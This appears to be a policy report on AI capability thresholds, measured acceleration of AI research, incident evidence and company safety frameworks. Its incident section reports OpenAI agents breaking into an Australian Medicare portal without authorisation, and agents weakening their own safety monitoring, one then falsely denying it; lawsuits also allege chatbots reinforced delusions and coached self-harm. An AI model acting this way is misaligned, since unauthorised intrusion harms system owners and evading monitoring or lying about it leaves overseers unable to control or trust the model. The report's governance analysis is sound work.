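In a follow-up with newer models, some of the same developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR (2026) judges that AI probably does speed developers up now, but the method has become less reliable because many developers no longer want to work without AI, and some kept back the tasks where they expected it to help most. METR (2026) therefore thinks its estimate probably understates the speedup. Pay was also $50 an hour instead of $150, which may have discouraged some people from taking part.

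Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't help with the others. The true saving is 25%. If the developer keeps the five that AI speeds up out of the trial, the researchers will find no saving at all. This mistake becomes more likely as AI becomes more useful.

### Assessments inside AI companies

Companies use their newest models internally before they release them, so public test results can be months out of date. Companies' private data is most useful for finding out whether AI is speeding up AI research. If it is, models may reach other thresholds sooner than past trends suggest.

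Companies have often relied on staff surveys and counts of code to answer this question. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey was small and its questions were too coarse. The 2025 developer trial is another reason to distrust such surveys. Counts of code can also mislead, for possible reasons that METR (2026) listed in July. AI might write more than twice as much code as a person for the same function. It might also speed people up twentyfold on minor code that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code and that they would not have written before.

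In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version called a factor above two plausible, and that METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. After reading the private version, METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

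The most thorough evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff, equivalent to two and a half people working full-time, spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on unreleased models, computing, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

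The main public evidence of faster AI progress is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

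These figures are strong evidence that progress has sped up, but they can't show whether it has passed a threshold of twice the old rate, because the interval includes values above and below 2. Whether progress meets a threshold can also depend on whether the threshold counts only the increase caused by AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to only about 1.7 times the old one. In early November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for accelerated research, which counts progress the company expects as well as what it has observed.

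Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders can examine the index but not most of this evidence. METR took no payment from Anthropic and had the right to say when its conclusions depended on redacted material, so its judgement deserves more weight than a company's statement about itself. But nobody outside the two organisations can check how METR interpreted that material, and METR says that much of it could plausibly be read in several ways.

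Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate, could explain the scores of the public models. The scores of newer, unreleased models make that explanation much less likely. A government that looks only at released models could miss an acceleration for months.

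### What a doubling says about researchers

If AI has doubled the overall rate of AI progress, it must have more than doubled the rate at which researchers improve methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For the total to double from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast as before.

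Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing for experiments are equally important, the rate at which researchers find better methods grows with the square root of their labour, so tripling the rate requires nine times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the first step and gets a range of four to nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones.

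METR guessed in a July analysis that doubling overall progress would require researchers to be only about 3.5 times as productive, so the required gain depends heavily on the model. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about twelve times, which fits Cotra's figure better, but METR has good reasons to doubt such reports. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

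The distinction affects how long the acceleration can continue. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, though the details of its bottleneck analysis are redacted. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, which agrees with Owen and Bye's result. If AI cannot take over the work that people still do, that work will increasingly limit the speed of the rest.

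### Google DeepMind's different answer

A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reached a different conclusion about its own research. In its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, it found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It said AI was automating some parts of the work but humans remained involved.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that the term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

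The two statements are compatible, because AI could be a major contributor to Google's progress while the overall rate stays the same, for instance if further improvements have become harder to find. Google's newer models may also have become more useful in the weeks between the statements. But a report with a stated method is better evidence than a remark in an interview, particularly one by an executive who benefits if people think the company is advancing quickly. A faster release schedule doesn't prove faster progress, since a company can divide the same progress among more releases.

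It is also quite possible that Anthropic sped up and Google did not. The companies use different models for their research and may measure progress differently. METR's estimate was lower, at 1.4, when it included all developers, which would fit that explanation, although METR also considers it possible that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities. A regulator could compare the companies properly only if both used the same measure and let the same outsiders check it.

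### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Tests give less warning if one generation of models can fail a task and the next can master it. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues argued that this happens. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models below a certain size scored close to zero, while larger ones scored much higher.

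Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. If a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets credit only when every digit is right, its score on whole answers goes from 1% to 8%, 33% and 77% as its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 40% to 60%, 80% and 95%. When they gave partial credit instead, many of the jumps became smooth curves. They also found that over 92% of the apparently emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

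Newer work suggests that metrics are only part of the explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text rather than by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain level, and then improved. This happened even with metrics that gave partial credit.

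The same year, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a particular task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They used the results to predict, in some cases, whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability without the extra training. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so such a prediction would give about a year's warning. But Snell and colleagues studied ordinary language and mathematics tests, and it is unclear how well the method works for dangerous tasks that take many steps.

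Genewein and colleagues add that scaling laws, the formulas that relate computing power to performance, have been highly predictive over a limited range, though some simple ones have failed. The dispute is another reason for testers to score the separate steps of a cyberattack as well as the complete attack.

### Gains after training

A model can also cross a threshold after its developer has finished testing it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call improvements that don't come from a better underlying model "non-model gains". A rule based only on training compute would miss all of them, and pre-release tests could miss many.

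Some of these gains come from letting a model work for longer. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model that beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text while it reasoned. Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Suppose a developer's test gives a model one attempt at each of 100 software flaws, and it finds 40, below a threshold of 50. If it has a 5% chance of finding each of the others on any further attempt, 20 more attempts at each would bring the total to about 78.

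The software around a model is another source of capability. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep system combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Outside groups have since built their own systems for finding flaws. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex hacking system around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Building such systems costs far less than training a new model, and once somebody publishes a good design, others can copy it.

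Someone may also combine a model with things its developer doesn't have, such as classified data or special equipment. In earlier research that Goemans and colleagues cite, specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. Developers can hardly test for this without the data or equipment, but only a few organisations have them.

Most software built on top of AI models doesn't make them more capable than they appeared in the developer's own tests, and simple tools matter less as models improve. If better underlying models remain the main source of new abilities, tests before release will still catch most dangers. Goemans and colleagues accept this and want other measures to complement those tests. They also describe a better approach to testing, in which testers ask what a person with given resources could get a model to do in a given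 time, instead of what the model can do. A teenager with $100 and a weekend might get very little from a model that a government with $10 million and a year could turn into a weapon. The threshold could then refer to the people the regulator is most worried about.

This approach requires a forecast of how techniques will improve, as well as more tests after release. A developer that allows a six-month margin for new techniques should repeat its tests at least every six months. Repeating them helps less once anyone can download the model.

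### Forecasts of advanced AI

A test can show officials that a model has crossed a threshold. To decide whether to prepare a law, they also need some idea of what will happen over the next few years.

In 2023 researchers asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for a 50% chance was 2047, a figure cited in Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). In a similar survey a year earlier, it was 2060. When the 2023 question was instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap suggests many respondents did not have firm views. The survey is now mostly useful as a record of what researchers expected before the models of the past three years.

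Other forecasts extend trends in computing. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for more efficient methods. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10, so effective computing power would grow a thousandfold in three years. If spending stopped growing but the other trends continued, that would take about four and a half years. If the true rate is between five and twenty times a year, total growth after five years could be anywhere from about 3,000 times to 3.2 million times. Genewein and colleagues therefore warn that a median forecast may not be very informative for decisions. These calculations also don't show how much computing power a given ability requires.

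Some forecasts from November 2026 give much earlier dates. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data. On that trend, the company's Claude models would lead its research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

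Todd's forecast of 2027 and the survey's of 2047 disagree less than the 20-year gap suggests, because they are about different events. The survey covered every task, including many unrelated to AI research, and its respondents answered three years earlier. The near-term forecasts also depend on a trend continuing. Genewein and colleagues think that progress with current methods may equally well reach its limits by the end of the decade, and that human-level AI may take longer than a few years.

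Much of the recent change in forecasts comes from the same evidence. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data, and Cotra and Mowshowitz were responding to METR's report on Anthropic. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached similar dates from different data. Some recent errors, however, were underestimates. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

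### Lead time and the speed of legislation

A forecast is most useful when compared with how long a response would take. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal, and the original timetable had most of its other duties starting in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. California's 2025 law on frontier models took about a year from introduction to entry into force, although legislators had spent much of 2024 on the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed.

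The table applies these two speeds to laws that legislators propose in December 2026.

| Forecast | Date | One-year law, in force around the end of 2027 | Law as slow as the EU's, in force in 2031 or 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd: Claude leads Anthropic's research | Mid-2027 | Too late | Too late |
| Todd: Anthropic's research is almost fully automated | End of 2027 | Only just in time, at best | Too late |
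| 2023 survey: machines better at every task | Median of 2047 | In time | In time |

The survey's median implies an even chance that the event happens before 2047, possibly before the slower law would apply, so someone who accepts that median could still want a faster law. A government could prepare without imposing its strictest rules now by passing a law whose main duties take effect only when models reach a stated level of capability. That would get the slow part of lawmaking done before the outcome is clear.

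The time between a warning and widespread access may be too short for any of these laws to work. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, does about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. If that gap holds, criminals could download a model with a dangerous hacking ability, and run it without the developer's safeguards, roughly half a year after a closed model first showed that ability. Even California's legislators would need longer than that to pass a new law. Officials would need existing powers to order repairs at a hospital, and the hospital would need people and money ready to make them.

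## Harms from AI systems in use

People who argue for capability thresholds assume that the harm AI does depends on what it can do. Many critics think it depends more on how widely people use AI, what they use it for and whether anyone catches its mistakes. If the critics are right, a test score is a poor reason to act early, and governments should pay more attention to adoption and to the places where AI could do damage. By late 2026 there were enough harms and alleged harms to compare the two views, although the records are incomplete.

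### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest version of the critics' view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will change society through the same slow process as earlier tools. They put electricity and the internet in the same category, so "normal" doesn't mean minor.

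Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that people often confuse. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation is the building of products that use them. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, which may require new laws, habits and forms of organisation. Benchmarks mostly measure progress in methods, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the benefits and harms to come from deployment.

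Electricity is their main precedent. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. The gains didn't show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station.

AI spreads especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour, for example to set insurance prices or assess criminal risk, and found that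 most still used decades-old statistical methods.

AI use can also be widespread but light. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if its capabilities improve suddenly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) claims that crossing a capability threshold will not bring sudden effects, because capability differs from power, the ability to change the world outside the model. On this view, an AI system that could run a company's accounts has no power over them until somebody gives it the passwords. People can therefore limit harm by controlling access, however capable the system becomes.

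### Resilience instead of restriction

If harm depends on the setting where AI is used, it makes sense to strengthen that setting. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, the capacity to limit damage and recover from it. They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences or a ban on open-weight models.

One of their objections is that the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread, so the limits would have to become harsher as training became cheaper. Nonproliferation would also leave many products dependent on a few models, so a flaw in one model could affect every product built on it. Something similar happened in the 2000s, when worms spread through computers that nearly all ran Microsoft Windows.

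They also doubt that a model can reliably refuse to do harm. If someone asks it for a persuasive email, it can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters and browser warnings can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals for resilience include early warning systems, compulsory incident reports, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, all of which have to be in place before harm occurs. Resilience is therefore a form of anticipatory governance, and the dispute with supporters of thresholds is mostly about which preparations to make.

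Some of the preparations conflict. Releasing powerful models openly would give more defenders access to them, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend cautiously supporting open release and being ready to change course.

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agrees that AI's effects on jobs will be slow, but thinks its dangers are abnormal because new ones emerge that even developers didn't foresee. He seems to favor stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

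Kapoor and Narayanan clarify in their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow-moving organisations to adopt AI. Slow diffusion therefore does not protect against misuse, and their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence is the history of automated tools for finding software flaws. For years, these tools have worked at a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them, but they came to be used mainly for defense because software makers ran them on their own code. The transition was still rough, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk as well.

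The essay argues that restrictions would help for only a few months before open-weight models caught up. That roughly matches Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity, but a few months could be very valuable to a hospital with security flaws to fix. The essay accepts that testing models before release could give defenders this time.

A bigger weakness is that resilience needs many agencies to co-operate and spend money. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little of this, and blame accumulated vetoes and procedures. A government that can restrict a model this month, but would need three years to get a hospital security programme funded, has a reasonable case for a temporary restriction, but it risks treating the restriction as a substitute for the programme.

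### How the thesis looks in 2026

The economic record fits the thesis so far. In May, Thompson noted that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But this is a fairly weak test of the thesis, because someone who expects AI to transform the economy in 2028 would also expect modest effects in 2026.

Rapid gains in capability don't refute the thesis either, because Narayanan and Kapoor always allowed for sudden improvements in methods. The thesis is harder to defend for AI companies themselves, which can put a new model to work on their own research the day training ends, without finding customers or persuading a hospital to change its procedures. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that the usual obstacles to diffusion are weak there. However,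 an August essay concluded from two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor list it among their most important essays in *At a glance*.

Both authors have allowed for this possibility. In 2025 they recommended early warning systems for recursive self-improvement. In the July lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless/until there's a discontinuity", but explained why he wasn't very worried about self-improvement. This is quite a large exception, because many supporters of early rules want them precisely in case a discontinuity happens.

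Their recent statements are more urgent. The abstract for Narayanan's talk *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) describes the automation of most cognitive labor as a possibility "worth taking seriously". Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". They still think people and organisations will set the pace.

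Other critics reject the comparison with past technologies altogether. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, disputes that AI is merely a tool. If AI is more than a tool, the history of electricity is a weak guide, because an AI system could look for ways around the limits its owner set, which a generator cannot do. From the opposite side, Watters (2026) objects to the word "normal" in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education. Calling a technology normal can make it sound like something people have to accept, although a school can still decide not to use it.

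### OpenAI's agents and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents provide the clearest evidence that harm can follow capability. By 16 October 2026, the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

In one case, an agent broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the agent, without a private account or a password, found a way to make the server run instructions sent through its public reporting page. The agent reached four government systems, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed public and non-public files. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor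 but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The breach began on 18 June. OpenAI found it in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity after another incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September, 84 days after it began, by emailing a public inbox.

This case fits poorly with the normal-technology thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to arise mainly from deployment, and they expect companies to shut down and redesign a misbehaving system long before giving it important work. But this agent did its damage during development, before any customer had adopted it, and the company didn't notice for about two months. The case also weakens their distinction between capability and power. Nobody gave the agent a password, but it was good enough at hacking not to need one. A model's power depends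 less on what people choose to give it as the model gets better at breaking into systems.

Capability made the breach possible, but it was only one of the causes. The server had a flaw that a human attacker could also have used, the agent could reach the internet, and OpenAI's monitoring failed to stop it. These conditions determined how bad the breach was, and fixing any one of them would probably have prevented it, which supports the case for resilience.

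The government's response was slow too. Services Australia, the agency that received the email, read it the next day but didn't inform the country's cyber intelligence agency until 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Albanese complained OpenAI had taken "way too long". His complaint is fair, but a faster warning would have had limited effect because staff checked the inbox only once a day.

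Monitoring is one of the main controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but agents can interfere with it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Even a harmless motive would be a problem, because a company that relies on monitoring needs it to work whether an agent is confused or hostile.

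### Harm from chatbots

Other harms can occur even when an AI system has no dangerous technical ability. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI over ChatGPT (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it. They say ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, coached people to harm themselves and helped users plan violent attacks.

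OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system can be perfect. The claims against the company are allegations, and causation will be hard to establish in many cases because someone who discusses suicide with a chatbot may already have been in crisis. The same chatbot may also have persuaded other people to get help.

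Capability thresholds for extreme risks wouldn't catch the alleged harm of chatbots reinforcing users' delusions, because those thresholds mostly concern weapons, hacking and automated research. A model could score zero on every test for those capabilities and still agree with a user who believes that the neighbours are poisoning the water. A more capable model might be safer if it were better at recognising the delusion. The alleged harm depends much more on how the model responds, the user's state of mind and the length of the conversation than on the model's capabilities.

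The amount of harm also depends on the number of users. If a chatbot with 500 million users seriously harms one in 100,000 of them, it harms 5,000 people, but a trial with 10,000 users would have only about a 10% chance of including one case. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, a chatbot can talk to millions of people every night, which no human persuader can do.

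These cases support the critics' claim that harm follows adoption and context, but they don't show that governments have to wait for harm before acting. In 2023 the makers of Microsoft's Bing chatbot evidently didn't expect conversations to last more than a few turns, and it misbehaved in longer ones. Developers now know about this problem and can test long conversations before release, using simulated users who are teenagers or delusional. Governments could require such tests once a product has a certain number of users or is popular with children, whatever its score on a hacking test.

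The states accuse OpenAI of violating existing consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). These laws are flexible enough that the states also raise a very different danger. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports a complaint about hacking. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits came after Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. As Dickinson would expect, general law can impose large costs, but only after the harm.

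### Call center jobs

Some changes are so gradual that it is hard to tell when they cross a threshold. Call centers are an example, because answering routine questions was one of the first jobs people expected chatbots to take. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call center employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots.

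This is less than 2% a year over nearly three years. But if employment would otherwise have kept growing by, say, 3% a year, it is now about 13% below where it would have been. AI may not explain the whole gap, since companies could also have cut staff because of weak demand or better websites.

The Philippines is one of the world's main suppliers of call center work. Its contact center and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to an industry association figure reported in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). This is compatible with Revelio's figure, because the association also counts other office work, and companies in rich countries may have moved jobs to the Philippines while cutting staff at home. The association also has a reason to sound optimistic. Even so, its figure makes it harder to claim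 that chatbots are simply replacing call center workers everywhere.

So far, the pattern looks much more like the slow spread of AI use than a sudden effect of greater capability. Models have improved greatly since 2023, while employment has fallen by just over 5%. That fall would have crossed a trigger set at 5% but not one set at 10%, yet the problem does not change in kind at either level.

Governments can respond to gradual change as it happens, so they have less need for a threshold set in advance. Gradual change can still harm workers, however. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the call center workers who left went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Retraining or support for lost wages would help them whether AI, a recession or a foreign competitor had caused the job losses.

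### What incident data can show

The lack of reliable counts makes it harder to compare these harms over time. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, relies on news reports. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it therefore inherits the biases of the news, in which a chatbot that insults a celebrity may get more coverage than software that wrongly refuses a thousand benefit claims.

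Company disclosures have a different bias, because the company decides where to look and what to publish. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because another incident led it to review old activity. Most of its 19 cases date from May or June, but that could reflect which records it searched rather than when its agents behaved worst. A competitor that has published nothing may have safer agents, or it may not have looked. Ranking companies by how many incidents they disclose would therefore penalize those that search most thoroughly.

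Reporting laws can reduce this problem but may leave gaps. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the European duty to report has key limitations. It illustrates the risk of underreporting with the Medicare breach and a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software.

A count of incidents also means little without a count of uses. Suppose agents carry out 1 million tasks in one year, with 10 serious incidents, and 20 million the next year, with 50. Incidents have risen fivefold, but the rate per task has fallen by three-quarters. A hospital deciding whether to use an agent should care about the rate, while a government deciding how many investigators to hire should care about the total. Waymo, the driverless car company, can report crashes per mile because it knows how far its cars have driven. AI companies could publish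 a similar count of use, such as the number of tasks their agents complete with internet access, but no common measure exists.

Incident data are most useful for showing that something can happen. One well-documented breach is enough to prove that an agent can break into a government server without being asked to, and investigators can trace how it did so. But researchers can't tell from nineteen disclosed cases how often agents misbehave, whether the problem is growing or whether capability is the cause. To separate the effects of capability from those of adoption, they would need to compare more and less capable models doing the same tasks with the same access.

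### Do extreme risks draw attention from present harm?

Some critics think thresholds for extreme risks do harm by drawing attention away from people AI is already hurting. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), argue that treating catastrophic AI as inevitable shifts governance towards speculative long-term risks and away from present-day action. They compare three texts: one from an institute that warns of human extinction, one by an investor who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, and one from researchers concerned with discrimination and exploitation. They find that each leaves out options the others would consider.

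Reading three manifestos can show how people argue, but not what governments neglect as a result. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves give a counterexample when they describe the EU's AI Act as focused on present harms. American states introduced about 700 AI-related bills in 2024, when the debate about catastrophic risk was already prominent. The attorneys general who sued OpenAI did not have to wait for that debate to be settled.

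Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments didn't test how governments divide their staff and money, where the two concerns compete more directly.

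Many measures serve both purposes, which reduces the competition between them. An incident reporting law could have revealed the Medicare breach sooner and could also be used to collect cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm. Whistleblower protection also serves both. The normal-technology thesis is not an argument against acting on present harms. A review in the law journal Jotwell notes that the thesis doesn't extend to laws on existing problems such as deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs.

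Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger version of the charge. If a government restricts powerful AI to a few licensed companies, those companies gain power over prices, workers and public information, so a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe could make ordinary harms worse, not just distract from them. This is a good objection to strict licensing. It is much weaker against a requirement that a company secure a dangerous model or warn hospitals about the flaws it can find, because competitors could meet the same requirement and stay in the market.

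## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

Some AI companies have promised to secure their most dangerous models without waiting for a law, mostly through if-then commitments. If a model gains a specified capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it or, in some cases, developing it further.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that if-then commitments are attractive because they settle who will act and what they will do without anyone having to predict when action will be needed. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a biology student through making a known virus, it will release the model only with filters that block such help.

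Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, pairing levels of ability with levels of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks stating at what point a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below that point.

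In Seoul, companies promised to set risk thresholds, but they mostly wrote capability thresholds. Testers can check whether a model gives good advice about viruses much more easily than they can estimate the probability of an epidemic.

### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie stronger security and release controls to capability thresholds, as Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. The table compares the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

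| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI |
| Lower threshold for weapons | Significant help for people with a basic technical background | Meaningful help for novices in making a known threat | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale |
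| Threshold for AI research | AI could replace all the company's researchers, or progress doubles for reasons that likely include automation | Lower: every researcher in effect gains a capable engineer as an assistant. Higher: AI fully automates research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI substantially accelerates progress, or could replace any team of AI researchers at similar cost |
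| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| Who changes the rules | The board, after consulting a separate trust | Company leaders, after advice from the same group | The company, which reviews them at least once a year |

Which dangers a framework covers matters as much as how it words its thresholds. A model that finds software flaws could cross a threshold at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation.

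At OpenAI's lower thresholds, the company must have safeguards in place before it releases a model. At the higher ones, it also needs them during development, and it promises to halt development until it has determined what safeguards would be adequate. Google DeepMind requires a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and it recommends stronger protection against theft as models become more capable.

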